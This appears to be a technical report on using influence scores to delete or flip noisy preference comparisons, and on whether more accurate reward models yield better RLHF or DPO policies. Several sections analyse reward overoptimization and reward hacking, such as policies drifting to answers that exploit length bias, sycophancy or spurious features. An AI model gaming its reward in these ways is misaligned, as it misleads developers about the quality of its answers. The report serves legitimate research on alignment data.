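# Does Removing Preference Data Flagged by Influence Scores Produce Better Language Model Policies?

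## From human comparisons to a trained policy, and how influence scores flag bad data

Developers tune large language models on human judgements of their answers. These judgements are usually comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer a person preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard procedure, developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then tune the language model to write answers that score well. Researchers call the tuned model the policy.

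Many of the labels are doubtful. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites earlier work in which human agreement with the recorded preferences was 76% for summaries, and two annotators agreed about 73% of the time for general instructions. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, say that 20 to 40% of preference data is noisy, a range they take from Gao, Alon and Metzler's *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). Disagreement doesn't always mean error, since two careful people can prefer different answers, but a dataset with that much disagreement probably contains many comparisons that a developer would rather not train on.

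Training-data attribution methods can find bad comparisons by tracing a model's behaviour back to individual training items. The best-known method, the influence function, estimates how a model's loss on a small trusted set would change if one comparison were given more weight in training. A developer can then delete the comparisons with the worst scores, or reverse their labels, and retrain the model.

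Removing flagged data produces a better policy only if it makes the reward model more accurate and the more accurate reward model then trains a better policy. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, for example, test only the first condition, by retraining a reward model on the pruned data and measuring its accuracy. Higher accuracy does not establish the second condition, because Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. In their experiments, reward models of similar accuracy produced quite different policies.

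### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer returns a single number instead of a next word. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons. Under that account, the probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards, passed through the logistic function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. A gap of 0 means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the training loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label:

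$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding the same constant to every answer's score for a prompt does not change it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best policy under the objective below does not change either.

Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Most benchmarks report it, as Razin and colleagues note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). It is a cruder measure than the loss because it ignores how far apart the two scores are. It also covers only the answers in the held-out set, while a policy in training keeps generating new ones.

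### Getting a policy out of it

With a reward model in hand, developers want high-scoring answers, but they do not want the policy to drift into text on which the reward model is unreliable. The usual objective trades one against the other:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the language model before preference tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the dominant algorithm in early large RLHF systems, according to Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). It optimizes this objective in a loop. The policy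 writes answers to sampled prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring answers more probable, with a limit on how much one update can change the policy.

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, without changing the language model's weights. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use an exact expression for the divergence this causes, $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Drawing 1,000 answers moves the output distribution by about 6 nats (the natural-log unit of information), and drawing 60,000 moves it by only about 10, so the method stays close to the original model. Benchmark accuracy also looks most useful for this method. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores strongly predict best-of-$n$ results, whereas RLHF results also depend on whether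 the policy and reward model come from the same model family.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. They start from the fact that the KL-regularized objective has a known solution: the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Turning that around expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The prompt term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains can go straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

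$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Each log ratio, times $\beta$, is the implicit reward of an answer, and the difference inside the brackets is the implicit reward margin. DPO gives a comparison more weight the more the current policy's ranking disagrees with the label. This is sensible for clean data, but if the label is reversed, the more firmly the policy favours the better answer, the more strongly training pushes the policy away from it. Cleaning the data also affects a DPO policy more directly because there is no separate reward model, though a lower loss on held-out comparisons does not necessarily mean better answers.

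Testing whether a policy has improved requires judging its answers by a standard other than the score it was trained to raise. Human judges are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in their place. Its score is called the gold reward. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. A smaller model's score is called the proxy reward, and this is what PPO or best-of-$n$ optimizes. Past some point, the proxy reward can keep rising while the gold reward stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design with current models, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The design gives experimenters as many gold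 scores as they like and full control over which labels are wrong, but the gold model only approximates human preferences.

### The influence score

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought influence functions from robust statistics into modern machine learning. They wanted to know how a model would differ if one training item had been missing. Retraining the model once per item would answer that but take far too much computation, so the influence function uses a derivative to estimate the difference instead.

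Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimize the average loss over $n$ comparisons. Now give one comparison $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that the fitted parameters become

$$\hat\theta_{\varepsilon} = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$$

At this new minimum the gradient of the whole expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, gives $H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta) = 0$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. So each unit of extra weight moves the parameters by $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$. The chain rule converts that movement into a change in the loss $L$ on the target set, the small validation set that stands for what the developer wants:

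$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla L(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

A positive score marks a comparison as harmful, meaning that more weight on it raises the target-set loss. Deleting the comparison amounts to giving it a weight of $-1/n$, so the predicted change in that loss is $-\mathcal{I}(z)/n$. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the DPO loss into the same formula but drops the minus sign, so its high scores mark helpful comparisons. From here on, this report uses positive scores for harmful comparisons.

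The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang describe as the resistance of the other training points. The more the other comparisons constrain a direction in parameter space, the less a gradient of a given size shifts the model in that direction.

The derivation assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss and parameters at its minimum. Neural networks violate the convexity assumption, and most training runs stop before the minimum. The standard fix is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian so that it has a usable inverse. Koh and Liang tested damping on a small image classifier that had not converged. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual effects of deletion correlated at 0.86. This result is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters and they deleted one image at a time. Cleaning a preference dataset can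 mean deleting thousands of comparisons together, and Koh and Liang leave changes of that size as an open question.

The formula also estimates only a comparison's effect on the target-set loss. It has no term for the answers that a policy will later write, so even a perfectly estimated influence score would not show whether those answers improve.

### Making it affordable

The number of entries in a Hessian is the square of the parameter count, so researchers compute influence only over the weights that LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains, a small set of matrices added alongside a frozen model. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used LoRA to reduce the trainable parameters of a 1-billion-parameter model to about 1.2 million, but the full Hessian would still have more than a trillion entries. Influence methods therefore avoid forming the full matrix, and they differ in how they do so.

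The conjugate gradient method solves the system of equations $(H+\lambda I)\,v = \nabla L$ by improving a guess for $v$ step by step. Each step needs the product of the Hessian $H$ with a single vector, which software can compute without building the matrix. Bae and colleagues explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that the answer is guaranteed to be exact only after as many steps as there are parameters, and that in practice people stop far sooner. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias solve one such system for each of 100 target comparisons, estimating the Hessian products from batches of 20 training comparisons. For each training comparison, they then take the dot product of its gradient with each solution and average over the target set.

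*DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the iteration. It replaces the Hessian with an average of simple matrices, each built from one training item's gradient. It then inverts each matrix and averages the inverses, whereas the correct procedure would invert the average. This approximation has a closed formula made of dot products between gradients. Its worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, which is why the method suits LoRA. On RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough to compute exact influence values for, DataInf's scores correlated more closely with the exact values than the alternatives' scores did, though the correlation generally fell as the LoRA matrices grew.

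The next obstacle is storing the gradients. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) train an 8-billion-parameter reward model in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. Each gradient takes up 160 megabytes even with LoRA, so they compress it to 256 kilobytes with a method that roughly preserves dot products. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 comparisons takes 11.1 hours and scoring takes another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for plain DataInf.

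The approximation that takes the least compute sets the Hessian to the identity matrix. The score then reduces to the negative dot product of two gradients, one from the training comparison and one from the target set. Zhang and colleagues compute this version, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias use it as a baseline called gradient similarity. It shows whether the comparison and the target set push the parameters in similar or opposing directions, but ignores how much changing the parameters would raise the loss on the other training data.

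### Random errors and shared tastes

The kind of label error affects what an influence score can catch. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on noise-tolerant preference tuning, defines random error in the standard way, with each label reversed with a fixed probability $\eta$ regardless of what the answers contain. If people truly prefer an answer with probability $p$, the noisy labels favor it with probability $\eta + (1-2\eta)p$. With 30% of labels reversed, a 90% preference looks like a 66% one. The preferred answer keeps a smaller lead as long as $\eta$ is below one half. Experiments are consistent with this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reports that reward models' predicted probabilities move closer to 0.5 as researchers flip more labels, and Gao, Alon and Metzler found that preference tuning still helped when 45% of the labels were noisy.

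Some apparent labeling errors are informative. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, as in the noisy experiments of Aouad and colleagues, most of the "wrong" ones occur where the two answers are nearly equal, and the reward model learns from their frequency that the comparison was close. Gao and colleagues always marked the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. They had to rescale their proxy reward models afterwards because such labels don't reflect the gold model's confidence. Deleting every minority label on close comparisons would distort the fitted reward gaps in the same way.

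Systematic bias is harder to deal with because the labels are skewed in one direction, and more data of the same kind repeats the skew. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) works through a case in which the annotators' condition shifts a preference from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits this data exactly will assign rewards about 0.12 apart to answers that deserve the same score. Policy optimization then pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers. According to studies collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, and RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew of this sort. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar bias toward whatever stance the user has signalled, so a dataset that covers both sides of every dispute can still train a reward model to favor agreement.

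An influence score computed on an ordinary held-out target set tends to expose a randomly reversed label, because the label conflicts with most comparisons like it. Labels that reflect a bias shared by the annotators are harder to detect because they agree with one another. If the same annotators labelled the target set, a comparison that rewards length alone may lower the target-set loss and be scored as helpful training data. Min and colleagues therefore build a target set for each bias they want to detect, which requires the developer to suspect the bias in advance. One set contains 2,629 comparisons in which the chosen answer is both helpful and short, and the other contains 171 in which it is helpful and free of flattery.

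### Deleting or flipping

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias delete the comparisons with the most positive scores, while Min and colleagues flip the labels of such comparisons. The influence function covers both treatments, since Koh and Liang also estimate the effect of replacing one training item with another as the new item's score minus the old item's score, divided by $n$. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, if the fitted model gives the recorded label probability $q$, the predicted effect of flipping is $1/(1-q)$ times that of deletion. When the model contradicts the label, for example with $q = 0.1$, flipping has a predicted effect only about a tenth larger than deletion. The effect is twice as large at $q = 0.5$ and ten times as large at $q = 0.9$. The predicted gain over deletion is therefore largest for comparisons whose labels the model has learned to reproduce, where the change is also biggest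 and the first-order estimate is least trustworthy.

A mistaken flag also does more harm under flipping than under deletion, because flipping replaces a good comparison with a false one instead of just removing it. When errors are purely random, reversing a wrong label corrects it. Biased comparisons are less clear-cut, because a long answer can be preferred for its quality, and reversing that label teaches the model a preference for brevity that nobody expressed. Corrections for length have already caused similar errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study in which balancing the data by length and separately modelling length in the reward both weakened the link between length and reward. Both also lowered overall preference accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

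## Retraining reward models after influence-based cleaning

Min and colleagues retrain a reward model on data cleaned with influence scores and measure its accuracy, as do Fein and Aranguiz-Dias. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a similar test on ten times as many comparisons. None of the three papers trains a policy, so their results are evidence only about whether cleaner data gives a better reward model.

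### Finding planted errors

Min and colleagues planted errors in real data so they would know which labels to look for. They drew 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human judgements on chatbot answers, and made the longer answer the winner in a fifth of them. The longer answer had already won most of those, so only 984 labels (6.56%) changed. For a second dataset, they asked two language models to rate how sycophantic each answer was, then reversed 4.17% of the labels so that the more sycophantic answer won. They did not alter comparisons where the two answers' ratings were far apart, which makes these errors fairly subtle. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each corrupted dataset and computed influence scores against the matching target set.

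Min and colleagues mainly measure detection by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a random corrupted comparison gets a higher score than a random untouched one, so guessing gives 0.5. Influence scores reached 0.800 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. The best of the other scoring methods, which used the reward model's own confidence in each label, reached 0.616 and 0.585. They also asked GPT-4o which answer was more helpful and flagged the comparisons where it disagreed with the label. At the same false-alarm rate, influence scores caught 5.3% more of the length errors and 14.8% more of the sycophancy errors. GPT-4o dates from 2024, though, and a current model might well close the 5.3% gap on length errors.

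An AUC of 0.8 sounds better than it is when errors are rare. Suppose a developer wants to catch 80% of the length errors. At that setting the detector correctly passes 66.4% of the untouched comparisons, so it flags the other 33.6%:

- corrupted comparisons flagged: 0.80 × 984 ≈ 787
- untouched comparisons flagged: 0.336 × 14,016 ≈ 4,709
- total flagged: about 5,500 of 15,000, of which about 14% are corrupted

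Deleting all the flagged comparisons would cut the corrupted share of the dataset from 6.6% to about 2.1%, but it would also remove more than a third of the data. The detector does worse on sycophancy. At the same recall, it passes only 48.9% of untouched comparisons, so it flags about 7,800, over half the dataset, and only 6% of those are corrupted. A stricter threshold would remove less good data but leave more of the errors in place.

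### Errors that were already there

The 14% figure somewhat understates the share of flagged comparisons worth removing, because Anthropic-HH contained bad labels before any were deliberately corrupted. Min and colleagues checked this by training on the original labels and taking the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores on the length target set. Four annotators, including two of the paper's authors, judged these and 100 random comparisons without seeing the recorded labels. They disagreed with the label in 47 of the flagged comparisons and 13 of the random ones. If the 4,709 false alarms in the example above contain errors at the random rate of 13%, they include about 600 more bad labels, which raises the share worth removing to about a quarter. The share could be higher, since comparisons with harmful scores are more likely to be mislabelled, but most of the deleted data would probably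 still be sound.

The survey also shows that deleting flagged comparisons is safer for the labels than flipping them, though it doesn't show which treatment leads to the better policy. Among the top 100 flagged comparisons, the annotators agreed with the recorded label in 38 and called 15 a tie. Flipping all 100 would therefore correct 47 labels and break 38, a net gain of nine. Even that gain is uncertain, since 85 tosses of a fair coin would produce 47 or more heads about one time in five. Deletion would remove the same 47 errors and lose only 38 good comparisons out of 15,000, which is too few to matter much.

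| Comparisons surveyed | Label wrong | Label right | Tie | Net labels corrected by flipping all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, top 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 | +9 |
| Length, random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 | −56 |
| Sycophancy, top 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 | +19 |
| Sycophancy, random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 | −26 |

These are also the 100 most suspicious comparisons in each dataset, less than 1% of the total. A developer who flips more labels has to go further down the ranking, where the scores are less extreme and a smaller share of the labels is probably wrong.

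### Accuracy after flipping

Min and colleagues flipped varying numbers of the labels with the most harmful scores in the corrupted datasets, up to one and a half times the number they had corrupted, and retrained the reward model each time. They report accuracy separately for validation comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer (2,629) and those in which people preferred the longer one (3,492). The last column below gives the average of the two accuracies, weighted by the number of comparisons.

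| Training labels | Shorter answer preferred | Longer answer preferred | All 6,121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted toward length | 49.93% | 44.93% | 47.1% |
| 3.28% flipped | 54.54% | 42.84% | 47.9% |
| 6.56% flipped | 59.37% | 40.78% | 48.8% |
| 9.84% flipped | 64.12% | 38.07% | 49.3% |
| Original, uncorrupted | 58.53% | 41.82% | 49.0% |

In the second column, flipping 9.84% of the labels raises accuracy by 14 points, to above that of the model trained on the original data. Min and colleagues suggest that the extra flips removed length bias already present in Anthropic-HH, which is consistent with their survey.

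However, the 2,629 comparisons in that column are also the target set. Min and colleagues used the influence scores to choose the labels whose reversal should most reduce the loss on those comparisons, and the retrained model then did better on them. This confirms that the scores predict the direction of the change in an 8-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't show that the reward model became more accurate on comparisons that weren't used to choose the flips. To show that, they would have needed to choose the flips using half of the set and test on the other half.

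The set also deliberately includes only comparisons where people preferred the shorter answer. A reward model that always picked the shorter answer would score 100% on this set and 0% on the other, where people preferred the longer one. Retraining moved the model some way in that direction. The model trained on the original labels picks the shorter answer in 58% of comparisons in both sets. After the largest round of flipping, the retrained model picks it in 64% of comparisons where people preferred the shorter answer and 62% of those where they preferred the longer one. For both models, the choice between shorter and longer has almost nothing to do with which answer people preferred.

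No reward model in the table ranks the full validation set better than chance, so the length experiment is a poor test of cleaning. A reward model that hasn't learned to tell good answers from bad ones can only replace one length preference with another. The flips were also imprecise. The largest round reversed 1,476 labels, but the detector's top 5,500 contain only 787 planted errors, so at least 47% of the flips changed labels that had not been corrupted.

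The sycophancy results look better. After 6.26% of the labels were reversed, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 71.9% on the 171 comparisons in the target set, where the less sycophantic answer won, and fell from 74% to 68% on 150 comparisons where the more sycophantic answer won. The total correct across both sets rose from 206 to 225 out of 321, and these reward models do beat chance. But the model trained on the original labels got 218 correct, only seven fewer than the model trained after the reversal. The target set was also used again as a test set, and the two sets leave out 750 of the 1,071 validation comparisons.

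### Tests on separate comparisons

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias avoided the overlap by computing influence scores against 100 target comparisons and measuring accuracy on 1,000 others. Their experiment was much smaller, with a Llama-3.2-1B reward model and about 8,500 comparisons from TL;DR, a dataset of human judgements of summaries of online posts. To save computation, they kept only short summaries and removed the posts, so the reward model had to judge each summary without seeing what it summarized. A correct label ranking a fluent but inaccurate summary lower would therefore look like noise.

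Deleting the 10% of comparisons with the most harmful scores raised accuracy by 1.5%, and no other amount of deletion did better. The gain was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test comparisons, an accuracy between 50% and 70% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the experiment could not have reliably detected an improvement of this size. The 1.5% is also the best of several results on the same test set, and picking the best result tends to overstate the gain. It is safer to conclude that the reward model did about as well with 15% less data.

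Gradient similarity, which ignores the Hessian, did no better than random deletion at finding harmful comparisons, but it was better than the full influence score at finding helpful ones. When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias deleted the 30% that it ranked as most helpful, accuracy fell to chance, compared with roughly 56% when they used the full influence score. They speculate that the Hessian matters mainly for harmful comparisons, because it shows whether a label is surprising given the rest of the data. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with their finding that the two methods largely agreed on which comparisons were the worst. If both delete much the same data, most of the difference in accuracy may be random variation.

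The results differ much more between the two ends of the ranking than between the methods. Removing the most helpful comparisons severely degrades the reward model, while removing the most harmful ones barely improves it. Influence scores clearly contain information about what the model learns from its data, but the flagged comparisons in this dataset did too little damage for their removal to help much.

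Driss and colleagues had enough data to measure a small gain. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model on 155,577 comparisons from users of Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two chatbots. The target set contained 6,796 comparisons on science, mathematics and coding, and the test set contained another 6,796. They tried influence functions and two related methods, TracIn and TRAK. TracIn adds up gradient dot products over the course of training, and TRAK compresses the gradients before applying a formula much like the influence function. After each deletion, they repeated the remaining comparisons to keep the number of training steps the same.

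| Training data | Test loss, best 90% kept | Test loss, best 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.627 | 1.764 |
| TRAK | 0.619 | 1.023 |
| TracIn | 0.643 | 1.739 |

Training on all the data gave a loss of 0.66 to 0.68, depending on the experiment, so deleting the worst tenth helped with every method. A model that gives every label a probability of one half has a loss of 0.693. A loss of 0.663 corresponds to a typical probability of 51.5% for the recorded label, and 0.627 to 53.4%. These results are the best evidence that influence-based deletion improves a reward model on comparisons it was not tuned to, but the improvement is modest and each deletion result comes from a single training run. Some of the gain may also come from selecting for subject matter rather than removing errors, because the target set covers technical questions and the training data is not limited to them.

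With all three methods, reward models trained on only the best-scoring 10% of the data did far worse than guessing. Driss and colleagues found that the shorter answer had won in 57% of the comparisons kept by influence functions and 81% of those kept by TracIn, compared with 40% in the full dataset. They think the reward model may have learned to rely on length as a result, though they did not test this directly. A developer who deletes data to remove one bias could accidentally introduce another this way, and the average score on the target set would not reveal it.

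Their own method lowered the test loss to 0.578, roughly twice the improvement from deletion. It gives each comparison a weight, trains the reward model, computes how each weight affected the target loss over the course of training, adjusts the weights and repeats. The larger improvement suggests that scoring the data once and applying a hard cutoff leaves much of the information in the target set unused.

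Repeated adjustment also makes overfitting visible. When Driss and colleagues tuned the weights to fit 3,000 expert-level comparisons, the first few updates lowered the loss on separate test comparisons, but later updates improved the fit to the target set while raising the test loss. One round of flipping gives less opportunity for this overfitting than many rounds of reweighting, but Min and colleagues could not have detected it if it occurred.

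### What counts as harmful depends on the target set

Min and colleagues also repeated their length experiment with the opposite target set, in which the longer answer always wins. The AUC for detecting the planted errors dropped from 0.800 to 0.202. Reversing the second ranking would give an AUC of 0.798, so the scores reflected the length difference almost equally well both times, but with the second target set they rated the planted errors as helpful. Scores from a mixed target set still detected the errors, though less well than scores from the set in which the shorter answer always wins.

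The source of the target comparisons matters too. With 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2, a newer dataset with more varied prompts and answers from a different model, the AUC was 0.620, even though the shorter answer won in all of them. The reward model's own confidence achieved about the same AUC without a target set. The number of comparisons mattered much less, and detection stopped improving at around 50 for length and 100 for sycophancy. A developer who knows which bias to look for could therefore label enough by hand in a day or so.

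A small expert target set can also help correct how a labeller weighs different criteria. Min and colleagues simulated an expert and a non-expert who weigh correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. The expert labelled 432 comparisons and the non-expert 8,218. The researchers used influence scores, computed against the expert's set, to split the non-expert's comparisons into a better and a worse half, then fitted a simple classifier to the split to get new weights for the non-expert. The non-expert's agreement with the expert rose by 15.8% from about 73%, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%.

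The target can be something other than a loss on comparisons. In a separate experiment, Driss and colleagues used a reward model to rank chatbots by the average score of their answers, and compared that ranking with one from human votes. The rank correlation was 0.541 with ordinary training, 0.565 with weights tuned to lower the loss on target comparisons, and 0.625 with weights tuned for the ranking itself. Lower loss on comparisons was therefore a weak substitute for an accurate ranking, even when the task was only to score existing answers.

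## Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Policy optimization moves the policy toward answers that the reward model scores unusually high. The fixed set of pairs used to measure accuracy contains few such answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tracks the accuracy of two reward models, with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, while summarization policies train against them. The two start out about equally accurate, but the smaller one loses accuracy much faster.

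### A rare answer with a high score

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, and answer C has a lot of that feature.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
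| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Suppose a developer tests this proxy on pairs of different answers sampled from the language model. About 92% of the pairs match A against B. The proxy ranks these correctly and ranks every pair containing C wrongly, so its accuracy is about 92%.

Best-of-$n$ sampling returns C whenever C is among the $n$ draws. Otherwise it returns A, unless every draw was B. The expected quality is therefore $0.4 + 0.5(0.98)^n - 0.3(0.49)^n$:

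| Answers drawn | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

A few draws help because they usually replace B with A, but with 19 or more the result is worse than with a single draw. Gans gives the two endpoints for the KL-regularized objective, where expected quality starts at 0.743 and falls to 0.4 as $\beta$ approaches zero. The accuracy and best-of-$n$ figures follow from the same numbers.

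A second reward model ranks B first, A second and C last, so it gets 92% of the test pairs wrong. With 64 draws it nearly always returns B, whose quality of 0.6 is higher than the accurate model's 0.54.

Three answers may look contrived, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, prove something similar for a whole range of answers. They measure gold reward as a percentile among the starting model's answers, and consider proxies that put the answers in a different order while keeping the same spread of scores. At the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, an answer at proxy percentile $u$ gets probability in proportion to $e^{u/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, which moves the policy about as far as best-of-9 sampling does, the top tenth of answers by proxy reward gets 63% of the probability and the bottom half gets 0.7%. Their formula gives these results for four proxies:

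| Proxy reward | Accuracy on random pairs | Average gold percentile of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order throughout | 100% | 0.90 |
| Worst half in reverse order | 75% | 0.90 |
| Best 40% in reverse order | 84% | 0.69 |
| Best half in reverse order | 75% | 0.60 |

The 84% model trains a clearly worse policy than one of the 75% models because its errors are among the answers that the policy ends up writing. *Chasing the Tail* concludes that a reward model that ranks the best answers correctly can be wrong about most of the others with little harm to the policy. But the paper's proof assumes that the proxy depends on gold reward alone, which rules out length bias, for example, because length bias gives equally good answers different scores.

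### What an influence score would have to measure

The method used to compute influence scores can also estimate how a comparison affects the final policy's gold reward instead of the target-set loss. The derivation below is original to this report and assumes that the policy is the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective.

Write $r_\theta$ for the reward model, $g$ for the gold reward, and $\pi^*_\theta$ for the policy that is optimal under $r_\theta$:

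$$\pi^*_\theta(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\theta(x)}$$

The quantity of interest is the expected gold reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*_\theta}[g(x,y)]$. Taking the logarithm of the policy and differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi^*_\theta(y|x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

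The second term in the brackets comes from $Z_\theta(x)$, which keeps the probabilities adding up to one. The gradient of $J$ is the expectation of $g$ times this expression, and the expectation of a quantity times another quantity's deviation from its mean is a covariance:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi^*_\theta}\big(g(x,y),\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big)$$

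In the linear reward model that Liu and colleagues use as an example, $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ is the list of the answer's features. The covariance then measures how each feature varies with true quality among the optimized policy's answers.

A policy-level influence score puts this vector where the target-set gradient was. Developers want a low loss but a high gold reward, so the sign changes:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{policy}}(z) = \nabla_\theta J(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

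A positive score still means that the comparison is harmful. Deleting a comparison $z$ should raise the policy's expected gold reward by about $\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{policy}}(z)/n$, where $n$ is now the number of training comparisons.

The Hessian and the training comparison's gradient are the same as before, so the two scores differ only in the target vector. Both vectors are weighted sums over pairs of answers, which makes them easy to compare. With $q$ for the probability that the reward model gives to a target label,

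$$-\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{target}}\big[(1-q)\,(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_w) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_l))\big]$$

$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi^*_\theta}\big[(g(x,y)-g(x,y'))\,(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y'))\big]$$

The ordinary score uses the pairs in the target set and gives the most weight to those that the reward model predicts badly. The policy-level score uses pairs of responses that the optimized policy would generate, and weights each pair by how much the two responses differ in true quality.

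In the three-answer example the difference is large. If the reward model has one adjustable number per answer, each entry of the covariance is the answer's probability times the gap between its quality and the policy's average quality. These entries leave out the factor $1/\beta$:

| Answer | Starting policy: probability | Starting policy: covariance | Optimized, $\beta = 0.01$: probability | Optimized, $\beta = 0.01$: covariance |
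|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | +0.077 | 77% | +0.089 |
| B | 49% | −0.070 | about 0% | 0.000 |
| C | 2% | −0.007 | 23% | −0.089 |

Under the starting policy, nearly all the benefit comes from raising A's score relative to B's. The optimized policy no longer produces B, so only the gap between A and C matters. Pairs of A and C are less than 4% of pairs sampled from the starting model, so a target set of 100 pairs would contain about four of them. Influence scores computed on that set would be high mostly for training comparisons that separate A from B.

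The derivation makes the same assumptions as ordinary influence functions, including that the reward model is at the minimum of its loss and that the change to the training data is small. It also treats the prompts, the reference model and $\beta$ as fixed, and assumes that the policy is the exact optimum for its reward. PPO usually stops before reaching that optimum, so the formula is then an approximation. A DPO policy always satisfies this last assumption because it is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward.

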